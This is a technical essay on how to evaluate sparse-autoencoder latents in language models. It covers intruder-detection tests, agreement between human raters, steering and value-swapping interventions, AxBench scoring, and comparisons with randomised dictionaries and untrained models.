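A low score may result from a bad label for a coherent latent. To rule this out, Paulo and Belrose tested whether people can recognise what activates a latent without putting it into words. Their test adapts an older one for topic models, which sort words into groups that tend to occur in the same documents. People easily find a theme in such a group, and in 2009 Chang and colleagues checked whether the theme was real by adding an unrelated word and asking people to pick it out. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) classifies this as a prediction task, because someone who understands the model's output should be able to recognise a corrupted version of it.

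In Paulo and Belrose's version, a person or a language model sees five short texts with highlighted tokens and tries to find the intruder. Four of the texts activate the latent at about the same strength, and the intruder activates only other latents. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, and were right 65% of the time. On texts with the strongest activations, they were right 78% of the time. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

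Language models did nearly as well as people at judging which latents are coherent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with human accuracy across latents. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.50 for detection scores, both of which depend on a written label. Paulo and Belrose also tried a faster method that uses a small embedding model to check whether active texts resemble each other more than inactive ones. Its correlation with human accuracy was only 0.48, possibly because the embedding model gives too little weight to the highlighted tokens.

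In a variant of the test, all five texts activate the latent, but the intruder activates it at a different strength. If latents were either on or off and had a single meaning, strong and weak examples would look alike, and the intruder could only be found by guessing, which succeeds 20% of the time. When four texts came from the top tenth of activations and the intruder from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. The content of the texts therefore tends to change with activation strength.

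Finding the intruder shows that the active texts have something recognisable in common, but not what it is. One person might pick the intruder because it is the only text without a refusal, and another because it is the only one without the word "sorry". Both would choose the correct text but disagree about the label. The test also can't show whether the latent misses other texts of the same kind, since every text in the test that should fit the theme already activates the latent.

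### What agreement between people would have to show

Human judgements are the usual standard for automatic scores, but human raters do not always agree with one another. Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025), in *SFAL*, asked four expert raters to judge 100 automatic labels for each of two models. The raters saw a label next to the latent's top examples. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated its soundness, meaning whether it truthfully describes the examples, and its completeness, meaning whether it covers most of them. Mercorio and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

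α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected,

which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.64 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.57 for Llama-3.1-8B. Mercorio and colleagues call this substantial agreement. Krippendorff himself recommended at least 0.80, and would accept values down to about 0.67 only for tentative conclusions, so both results fall short of his standard.

Fuzzing scores tended to be higher than the human ratings, and correlated with them at 0.47 for Gemma and 0.59 for Llama. Mercorio and colleagues proposed a score that needs less computation, which checks whether latents with similar labels also tend to be active together. With the best text-embedding model, this score correlated with the human ratings more strongly than fuzzing did for Gemma, at 0.66, but slightly less strongly for Llama.

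Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement. *C²R* (2026) reports that its judge, GPT-5-mini, matched human answers 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between them was only 0.74. This can happen when nearly all answers are the same. If two raters each approve 95% of labels at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them.

People who use labels accurately can still disagree with each other. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people used labels to decide which of two similar texts activates a latent. With the best labels, they averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50, or 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two raters with this accuracy would choose the same text only about 78% of the time if their mistakes were independent. They might be interpreting the same label differently.

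A label has a shared meaning only if people agree on which responses show the behaviour. To test this for "refusal", raters could classify a varied set of model responses as refusals or not, without any information about activations, and their agreement would need to reach an alpha of at least 0.80. The set would need to include borderline cases such as "Please provide the input", the reply behind Rosser's "refusal" atoms. If raters disagree about those, the word needs a clearer definition before anyone uses it to test a component.

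A second group, working independently, would then describe the component from texts of all activation strengths. The descriptions can be worded differently, but raters given different descriptions, one each, should pick the same new texts. These texts should include near misses and texts that activate neighbouring components, because raters easily agree on obvious cases. Finally, the texts that most raters pick would have to be the ones that activate the component, in a sample where texts appear as often as they do in ordinary use. This needs a separate check, because people can agree perfectly about which responses are refusals while a latent labelled "refusal" is inactive on most of them.

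The human studies so far are too small to establish this kind of shared meaning. Paulo and Belrose used two raters, *SAEExplainer* used three, and Mercorio and colleagues used four. None of these studies had people write labels independently and exchange them.

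## Interventions on activations

A component can track a behaviour perfectly even if the model doesn't use that component to produce the behaviour. Suppose a latent is active on every refusal and on nothing else. An earlier layer may already have determined that the model will refuse, and the latent may respond to a trace of this that no later layer uses. The label "refusal" would then score well on every test of when the latent is active, but changing the latent would not affect whether the model refuses.

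*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses Freiesleben's definition of representation, which has two conditions. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer add without it. Evidence for the second condition has to come from interventions.

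### Ablation, steering and value-swapping

An intervention changes an activation vector while the model is running and passes the result on to the later layers. For an SAE latent with activation f(x) and decoder vector d, the common interventions all have the form

x′ = x + δd,

and they differ only in the number δ.

| Intervention | δ | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | −f(x), or f̄ − f(x), where f̄ is the latent's average activation | Whether the behaviour depends on the latent's activation on this input |
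| Steering by addition | A fixed number c, positive or negative | Whether pushing along the direction changes the behaviour |
| Steering by clamping | α − f(x) | Whether holding the latent at the value α changes the behaviour |
| Value-swapping | f(x_source) − f(x) | Whether the latent carries the information that differs between two inputs |

Clamping has this simple form only if the intervention adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, as *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) does. Otherwise, losing that part also affects the output. Researchers can also steer by changing weights instead of activations.

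Value-swapping uses two inputs. Suppose the model computes (1 + 4) × 2 = 10, and a researcher thinks one component holds the sum in brackets. The researcher runs the model on (3 + 3) × 5, records the component's value, and inserts it while the model computes the original problem. If the component holds the sum, the answer changes from 10 to 12.

Each intervention can give misleading results. If ablating a component has no effect, the model may still use it, because other components may serve the same function. Steering can instead overstate a component's role, because adding a large vector can affect later layers in ways that the component never does at its normal activations. Value-swapping keeps the component within its range on real inputs, but the new value may not fit the rest of the activation.

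### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies value-swapping to facts about entities such as cities. Suppose a researcher has found latents that supposedly represent the country a city is in. The researcher takes their values from a prompt about Tokyo and inserts them while the model processes a prompt about Paris. RAVEL has two requirements:

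- The target attribute must change, so the model should now continue "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan".
- The other attributes must stay the same, so the model should still say that people in Paris speak French.

The benchmark scores each requirement separately and averages the two scores. Only an average well above 0.5 is evidence that the latents separate the country from the other attributes, because an intervention can average 0.5 without separating them. Replacing the entire activation for Paris with the one for Tokyo would change the country every time, but it would also change every other attribute on which the cities differ, so it would score 1 on the first requirement and 0 on the second. Doing nothing would score 0 and 1, which also averages 0.5.

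The same two requirements apply to behaviours. If a researcher swaps the values of some "refusal" latents between a request that the model refuses and one that it accepts, the model should accept the first and refuse the second. It should still reply in the same language, understand the topic, and give the same answer when asked whether the request is harmful.

### What a sound steering test needs

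Steering is easier to apply to behaviours than value-swapping because it requires only a direction, not pairs of inputs with known values, but its results are also easier to misread. Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's main demonstrations with open SAEs for Llama 3.1. They reproduced basic steering, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context.

A test needs several steering strengths in both directions. A strength is meaningful only relative to the length of the activations it changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B at the layers they steered. An added vector of length 10 is about 29% as long as a typical activation in Llama but only 0.6% as long in Qwen.

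The test also needs random directions of matched size, because any sufficiently large change can disrupt a model. If an activation has length h and the added vector is perpendicular to it with length c, the new activation is longer by a factor of

√(1 + c²/h²),

and its cosine with the original is the reciprocal of that factor. In Qwen's own completions, the average length is about 840. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1,000 to such an activation makes it 1.55 times as long and reduces the cosine to 0.64. An effect on behaviour is evidence about a particular direction only if random directions that distort the activations equally don't have the same effect.

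Researchers should choose the detector for the behaviour before they read any steered text. Otherwise, they could find a theme in almost any change and count it as a success. The detector must also distinguish the absence of the behaviour from broken output. If steering makes a model produce only repeated words, a search for stock refusal phrases will find none, and the direction will appear to suppress refusal.

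Side effects on unrelated tasks and on text quality need separate measurements. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe a common check that counts a completion as broken if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. Text that keeps repeating the same phrases passes this check, so they also measured lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) relative to unsteered answers to the same prompts. In some conditions, the common check found no broken completions even though diversity had fallen to about a third of the unsteered level. Measuring how predictable the text is to the unsteered model doesn't detect this repetition either, because repeated phrases are highly predictable.

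### A label that steering did not confirm

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied these precautions to a behaviour of chat models. When asked what fascinates them, these models draw on a narrow vocabulary, which in Qwen consists of words like "consciousness" and "existence". They studied the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs with about 32,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents respectively. Only the Llama SAE had been trained on the chat version of its model. For each model, they collected answers to 20 introspective questions and 20 practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup, and ranked latents by how strongly they were associated with the vocabulary. They labelled latents based on the answers that activated them most.

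Latent 26221 in Qwen was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on answers with openings like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". To test the label, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added the latent's direction at different strengths while the model answered eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?". They sampled 12 answers to each question and searched them for ten patterns typical of disclaimers. The table also shows results for two comparison latents on six other prompts.

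| Length of the added vector | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 26221: answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Latent 22082: answers with philosophical vocabulary | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Latent 2932: answers with philosophical vocabulary | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |

Suppressing and amplifying latent 26221 both made disclaimers rarer, so its direction does not simply produce disclaimers. At +500, many answers took on a contemplative voice, and one described the model as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of this voice rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. Testing suppression alone would have made the label seem correct, because the disclaimers disappeared.

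The new voice was often incoherent, however. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 had reasonable lexical diversity and no repeated five-word sequences, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Latent 2932's philosophical vocabulary also disappears at +1,000, but 89% of those completions were loops or jumbled words, so the drop reflects a breakdown of the text rather than a second voice.

The example from Gemma is cleaner. Latent 3997 had a label that combined AI self-disclaimers with comparisons to humans. When the latent was suppressed at −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of 36 answers, while answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. Lexical diversity barely changed, and 89% of the answers were intact. Since every answer used the "we" voice, 61% contained both that voice and a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the change as one voice replacing another.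 The drop in disclaimers fits the original label, but the label gave no reason to expect the shift from "I" to "we".

It is unclear how often steering reveals a second voice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied a criterion fixed in advance to the 50 top-ranked latents in Qwen, using 12,000 completions. It flagged one latent, which they rejected after reading the texts, and did not flag latent 26221. They attribute the lack of further cases to Qwen's text having already become repetitive at the steering strengths needed to change its voice. The labels also came from the study's own collection of answers, and using texts from a broader source might have led to better labels.

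### Several latents at once

Steering several latents together can reveal effects that steering them one at a time misses. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three latents in Qwen with the labels "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". The cosines between their directions were −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the sum of the three unit vectors has length

√(3 + 2(−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)) ≈ 1.91.

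Suppressing all three at −500 therefore adds a vector of length 956. A fair comparison with a single latent uses about −1,000, not −500.

Suppressing any one of them at −500 left answers to practical requests intact. Suppressing all three at once produced some texts that were laid out like recipes but had meaningless codes in place of content, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". The table compares this with other changes of similar size. Its last two columns show the share of completions that failed the common check for broken text and the completions' lexical diversity relative to unsteered answers.

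| Change to Qwen's activations | Completions with placeholder codes | Failed the common check | Relative diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three latents, at −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| "Philosophy of mind" alone, at −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, at −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five sets of three unrelated latents, at −500 | 0 of 360 | 8.3–54.2% | 0.30–1.17 |

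The placeholder codes were much more common with the chosen three latents than with random directions or unrelated latents, but general damage was not. Random directions failed the common check about twice as often as the three latents, and they reduced diversity as much as the single latent did. Because random directions also cause damage, a comparison with them has to cover the kind of damage as well as the amount. The evidence for the codes is limited, since six of the seven cases came from two prompts, the recipe and instructions for changing a tyre.

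Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model needs at least some of the three latents to fill its sentences with meaningful content. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it subtracted the same vector at every token, whether or not the latents were active. They had chosen the latents for being more active on introspective answers than on practical ones, so there may have been little activation to remove while the model was writing a recipe. Subtracting a direction that is absent shifts the activation in the opposite direction. Ablation would be a better test of whether the model needs the latents, because it removes only the activation they contribute.

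On Gemma, the special damage appeared when three latents were amplified instead. At +200, 58% of the answers to practical requests failed the common check, compared with none for a single latent at the same strength and 1.7% for random directions of matched length. On Llama, suppressing three latents at −10 broke 20.8% of the practical answers, while suppressing just one of them broke none. But when the single latent's vector was made as long as the joint one, it broke 12.5%, which was no longer clearly different from the joint result. Random directions of that length broke none. The latents' directions therefore did more damage than random ones, but much of the apparent extra damage from combining latents came from the joint vector's greater length.

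The clearest case of successful steering was also in Llama. Amplifying latent 38565 at +10 brought its characteristic vocabulary into 50–80% of the answers to each practical request, and 83% of the answers were still intact. The latent's label, "encyclopedic AI-capabilities", describes something its direction can add to fluent text.

### How small a change has an effect

A large change to a model's activations can disrupt the model whatever the change's direction, so it also helps to find the smallest change that has a noticeable effect. Changes tend to make little difference in later layers until they reach a certain size. One hypothesis is that this tolerance protects the computation from interference between overlapping features. If so, a change along a direction the model uses should affect later layers at a smaller size than a change along a random direction.

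Preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B tested this with difference-of-means directions, which need labelled examples. For English and Mandarin, the direction is

v = E[x | Mandarin] − E[x | English],

where each average is over the activations for 30 prompts that match in everything but language. Other directions contrasted male with female and Python with Haskell, two programming languages. The researchers took activations from new prompts at an early layer, turned them gradually towards each direction while keeping their length constant, and measured how much the activations near the end of the model changed.

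The difference-of-means directions had an effect at much smaller angles than SAE directions, which mostly behaved like random ones. This held for the latents most active on a prompt, for random latents, and for latents active on the opposite class, such as Mandarin latents on English prompts. Adding vectors without keeping the length constant gave the same pattern. The random directions were a demanding baseline because they were differences between the activations of random texts, so they tended to lie along directions in which activations naturally vary.

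The result is evidence that typical SAE directions aren't special to the model. But the comparison also favours broad properties such as the language of a text, which affects almost every later word. An SAE may divide "Mandarin" among many narrow latents, so a weak response to one of them could mean that it is a small part of a real feature rather than an artefact. A direct test would compare the difference-of-means direction with the combined direction of all the latents that distinguish the two languages.

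### AxBench and simpler methods

A direction can pass these tests and still be a poor way to control a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. The simplest is to ask for the concept in the prompt. Others use fine-tuning or directions computed from labelled examples, including differences of means. Each method has to introduce the concept while the model follows an ordinary instruction, such as to write a concert review.

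A language model rates every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which is 0 if any rating is 0. Two examples from Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scoring, show how it works. With a "China" latent amplified, a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama produced a guide to Beijing. It scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so the overall score was 0. With an "alcohol" latent amplified, a question about how to say "good evening" in French produced the right answer, followed by a warning about excessive drinking. Its ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5.

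In *AxBench*, prompting scored 0.894 on average, difference-of-means directions 0.239, and SAE latents 0.165. SAE latents would average 0.165 if 11% of their answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0. SAEs also did worse than simple baselines in a separate test of concept detection in text.

These numbers matter for choosing a way to control a model, but they are weaker evidence of what a latent represents. Prompting has an advantage because chat models are trained to follow instructions, and its success doesn't identify any component. Difference-of-means directions are a fairer comparison because they intervene in the same way as SAEs, and their lead over SAEs is much smaller than prompting's. The SAE score also depends on automatic labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A latent labelled "baseball" will fail the test if it makes the model write about stadiums, even if it does so consistently.

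Jørgensen and Hansen addressed this problem by choosing and labelling latents with human annotations. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people ask questions and tag them with topics such as "baseball". A latent counted as detecting a tag if it was active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. To compare tags of different frequency, Jørgensen and Hansen calculated the F1 score as if each tag applied to a fixed share π₀ of posts. With hit rate h and false-alarm rate a, this is

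F1 = 2h / (2h + a(1 − π₀)/π₀ + 1 − h).

Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, so false alarms sharply lower a latent's score. A latent that flags 80% of the posts about baseball and 1% of the others scores 0.14, while one that flags 30% of the baseball posts and 0.01% of the others scores 0.43. The method therefore favours specific latents over sensitive ones. They also required some evidence that a latent affects the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latents and tags.

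They tested these latents on Gemma-2-9B with the AxBench scoring, choosing the best strength for each latent separately. For several forums, the scores were close to those Wu and colleagues reported for fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, but below those for prompting. The good results at layer 17 are more convincing because that layer was not used to develop the method. The same approach did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

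The reply shows that at least some latents steer much better than the original averages suggest. It does not show that the original comparison was wrong about typical latents, because it changed the concepts as well as the latents. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because tags are simpler than automatic labels. SAEs are attractive partly because they are unsupervised, but this method needed posts that people had already tagged to find the useful latents. Similar data could have produced a difference-of-means direction for each tag.

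Amplifying a latent isn't enough to confirm its label, because the Qwen experiments show that a label can fit one direction of steering and not the other. Jørgensen and Hansen only amplified latents, so their results don't show whether suppressing a latent removes its concept. They accept that steering is "controlled damage" and of limited use in practice, but their claim that successful steering can confirm a label as the "ground truth" is too strong.

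### Component, label or choice of latent

When intervening on a latent labelled "refusal" doesn't change refusals, the problem may be the latent, its label, or the choice of that latent over another. Jørgensen and Hansen separated some of these explanations by comparing randomly chosen latents with latents their method selected, using the original automatic labels for both. The selected latents did better, so part of the improvement came from the choice of latents rather than from better labels.

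The judge also caused some failures. Amplifying a "Spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and amplifying a "cavalry" latent added a horse to a sentence about a chicken. The judge gave both answers 0 for the concept. Reading the same label more strictly or more loosely would therefore change the result without any change to the latent.

Further comparisons can narrow down the cause of a failure:

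- If the steered texts have a consistent theme that differs from the label, the label is at fault. A new label written from these texts needs testing on other prompts.
- If another latent in the same dictionary changes refusals without much damage, the researcher chose the wrong latent.
- If no latent or small group of latents works, but a direction computed from labelled refusals does, the dictionary has probably not isolated what controls the behaviour.
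- If the labelled direction fails too, the layer may be the wrong place to intervene, or no single direction there may control refusals.

Clamping latent 22373 in Phi-3 Mini also damaged unrelated abilities. Changing the activations by the same amount in random directions would show how much of that damage any change of that size would cause. Suppressing the latent on prompts the model normally refuses would show whether refusals depend on it.

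### Interpretability scores and steering

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs whose latents have better labels also steer better. They compared 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured the average auto-interpretation score, then steered with 100 labelled latents and scored the results using the AxBench method.

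Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. τ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). If there are few ties, the SAE with the better labels is therefore also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

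The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with τ = 0.54 when about 50 latents were active per token. It was close to zero or negative at 520 and 820 active latents, although these estimates are uncertain because each is based on 15 SAEs. By contrast, Jørgensen and Hansen found that high sparsity made little difference to steering once they had selected the latents.

Selection also changed the results of Wang and colleagues. They looked for latents that strongly affect the model's confidence in its next token, measured by

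C_k = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ,

where the sum is over the k most likely tokens and pⱼ is the probability of token j. Choosing latents whose amplification changed C_k the most improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among the SAEs with these selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that interpretability doesn't predict usefulness for steering among the most effective latents. Selection could also have removed the correlation by making the SAEs more alike in how well they steer, so that the remaining differences were mostly noise. The study compares averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the better-labelled latents within a single SAE steer better. Finding out whether an individual latent steers well still requires an intervention, even if its interpretability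 score is high.

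## Comparison with randomised dictionaries and untrained models

A latent can get a good interpretability score, or a strong result in an intervention, for reasons unrelated to its label. Researchers estimate how easily this happens by using a randomised baseline, in which they replace a learned part of the procedure with random numbers, repeat the test and compare the scores. If the score hardly changes, the original score is not evidence for the learned structure that the random numbers removed.

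Suppose 90% of the latents in a normal SAE pass some test and 80% of those in a randomised one do too. If an analyst doesn't know which SAE a latent came from, a pass multiplies the odds that it came from the normal one by only 0.90/0.80 ≈ 1.1. If 8% of the randomised latents passed, the factor would be about 11.

Researchers can randomise the language model's weights to test whether a score depends on what the model learned. To test whether it depends on what the SAE learned, they can keep the trained model and randomise the directions in the dictionary.

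### SAEs trained on untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison trained SAEs on the Pythia family of models, which they tested at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- a model with new random weights throughout, including the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), where each matrix kept its original mean and variance
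- a model with new random weights everywhere except in the embeddings and in the matrix that turns final activations into token scores
- the model exactly as it was before its first training step
- a control with trained weights, but with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word had a different vector every time it appeared

The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with 32 latents active at a time. Heap and colleagues took 100 random latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write labels for them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a random active example above a random inactive one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

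In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the randomised ones overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomised versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed in larger ones. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues, in Anthropic's first large SAE study in 2023, found that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The randomised models were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction.

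The results held when Heap and colleagues used ten times as much training text on two of the models and when they varied the size and sparsity of the SAEs on another. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones, but their labels scored about the same, which suggests that the score is also insensitive to SAE quality.

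The control was bound to fail because its activations have no stable relation to the text that the judge reads. Its failure shows that the judge doesn't score labels well when there is no pattern to describe. The model with random embeddings is more informative. Its token vectors carry no meaning, yet the labels still scored well, apparently because each token always had the same vector.

### Why random networks have readable latents

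Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that text is already sparse and random weights preserve this. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, and a layer multiplies it by any matrix W, the result is

Wx = Σⱼ zⱼ(Wdⱼ).

The directions have changed, but the coefficients zⱼ are the same, so they are just as sparse. Token identity is an extreme case, since exactly one of about 50,000 vocabulary tokens is present at each position. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B had roughly 262,000 latents, which is enough to give every token its own.

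The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. They passed the data through a small random network with a ReLU step, and did the same with Gaussian noise that had no sparse structure. Before this step, SAEs needed far fewer active latents to describe the artificial data than to describe the noise equally accurately. Afterwards, the difference was small, so the random network seems to have produced some sparsity whatever its input. Word vectors trained on real text also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network. Both explanations therefore have some evidence, but the experiments don't show which matters more in a full language model.

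Some interpretability researchers replied that the comparison was less damaging than it looked because the latents of random models mostly detect single tokens. A latent that is active only on the word "papers" is easy to label, so it scores well without representing anything the model has learned. The published examples fit this explanation. Heap and colleagues show three randomly chosen latents for each version of Pythia-6.9B. All nine latents from the randomised models each activated on a single token in their strongest examples, such as "papers", "small" or "Stark". One of the three latents from the trained model also activated on a single token, and another responded almost entirely to "Development".

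To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of its total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ.

With base-2 logarithms, a latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, average entropy tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

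High entropy suggests abstraction only when combined with a good score, because the noise control had consistently high entropy and useless labels. In the randomised models, latents that were active on more tokens generally had worse labels. The trained model had some latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. An SAE on a random model doesn't seem to produce many of these, so comparisons between models should match latents on entropy before comparing their scores.

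Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction. A latent that activates on "make", "makes" and "making" has higher entropy than one that activates only on "make", but it is hardly more abstract. A latent for refusals could have low entropy if most of its activation fell on the word "sorry", or high entropy if it stayed active throughout the reply. In either case, the entropy would not show whether the latent was related to refusing.

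Trained and random models differ more clearly in how their latents affect one another. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses one SAE for the input of a part of the model and another for its output, and measures how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly. These rates of change form the Jacobian, a matrix with entries Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂gⱼ for output latent fᵢ and input latent gⱼ. In a sparse Jacobian, most entries are near zero, so each output latent depends on few input latents. The Jacobians of trained models were always sparser than those of the corresponding random models, and training the SAEs to make the Jacobians sparse had a much larger effect on trained models. This is evidence that latents can reflect learned computation, although a sparse Jacobian doesn't show that any particular label is right.

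### Freezing parts of the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE instead. Alongside each normal SAE, they trained three restricted versions on the same data:

- With a frozen decoder, every decoder vector keeps its random starting direction, and the encoder learns which vectors to use.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder vector can move as long as its cosine with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.
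- With a frozen encoder, every encoder vector keeps its random starting direction. The SAE learns only the decoder and how strong a response must be to count as active.

The starting directions were either uniform or matched random vectors. Uniform vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Matched vectors come from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so more of them lie near directions in which the activations vary a lot. Matched vectors therefore contain some information about the model, even though they are random.

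The abstract reports that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The frozen decoder with matched vectors achieved the probing score, and the soft-frozen decoder achieved the editing score. The table gives averages over three training runs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active at a time. The first number in each cell is for the BatchTopK design and the second is for JumpReLU.

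| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 / 0.852 | 0.721 / 0.704 | 0.849 / 0.843 | 0.720 / 0.722 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.785 / 0.789 | 0.659 / 0.672 | 0.723 / 0.735 | 0.728 / 0.739 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 / 0.457 | 0.669 / 0.702 | 0.768 / 0.771 | 0.562 / 0.591 |
| Frozen decoder, matched | 0.570 / 0.578 | 0.692 / 0.694 | 0.797 / 0.790 | 0.554 / 0.551 |
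| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 / 0.609 | 0.638 / 0.635 | 0.731 / 0.747 | 0.641 / 0.623 |
| Frozen encoder, matched | 0.112 / −0.017 | 0.609 / 0.652 | 0.682 / 0.720 | 0.400 / 0.423 |

The interpretability scores also depend on the version. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88, close to the fully trained one, but with a frozen encoder only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some of the best-scoring latents in both versions were still labelled with fairly abstract themes, such as future events and deadlines, or words expressing kindness.

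The editing scores come from RAVEL, where an intervention that doesn't separate a city's attributes averages about 0.5. Guessing also scores 0.5 on the probing test, so comparing how far each SAE scores above 0.5 is more informative. For BatchTopK, the frozen decoder with matched vectors keeps 87% of the fully trained SAE's advantage on probing (0.192 out of 0.221) but only 25% on editing (0.054 out of 0.220). This makes sense because probing uses only the latents' activations, which depend on the learned encoder, while editing writes decoder vectors back into the model.

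At other sparsity levels, the frozen decoder did slightly better on editing. With 160 or more active latents, Korznikov and colleagues report scores of 0.57–0.62 for the frozen decoder and 0.72–0.74 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE. Editing scores therefore do distinguish a learned decoder from a fully random one in this layer. Their conclusion that editing scores can't distinguish learned representations from random vectors holds only for the soft-frozen version.

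The results for layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B look like near-equality on editing for a different reason.

| SAE | Gemma: probing, one latent | Gemma: editing | Llama: probing, one latent | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.806 / 0.813 | 0.512 / 0.511 | 0.766 / 0.798 | 0.533 / 0.527 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.758 / 0.736 | 0.509 / 0.509 | 0.752 / 0.768 | 0.519 / 0.521 |
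| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.709 / 0.727 | 0.492 / 0.493 | 0.709 / 0.685 | 0.486 / 0.485 |
| Frozen decoder, matched | 0.730 / 0.727 | 0.493 / 0.493 | 0.689 / 0.500 | 0.491 / 0.485 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.722 / 0.701 | 0.492 / 0.494 | 0.713 / 0.682 | 0.492 / 0.498 |
| Frozen encoder, matched | 0.638 / 0.650 | 0.491 / 0.492 | 0.681 / 0.620 | 0.482 / 0.489 |

In these layers, even the fully trained SAEs score barely above 0.5 on editing. One of the Llama dictionaries, the JumpReLU version with a frozen decoder and matched vectors, had collapsed during training. It explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.500, but it still scored 0.485 on editing. The scores are similar because none of the SAEs edited well, so they provide little evidence about whether learned directions are better than random ones.

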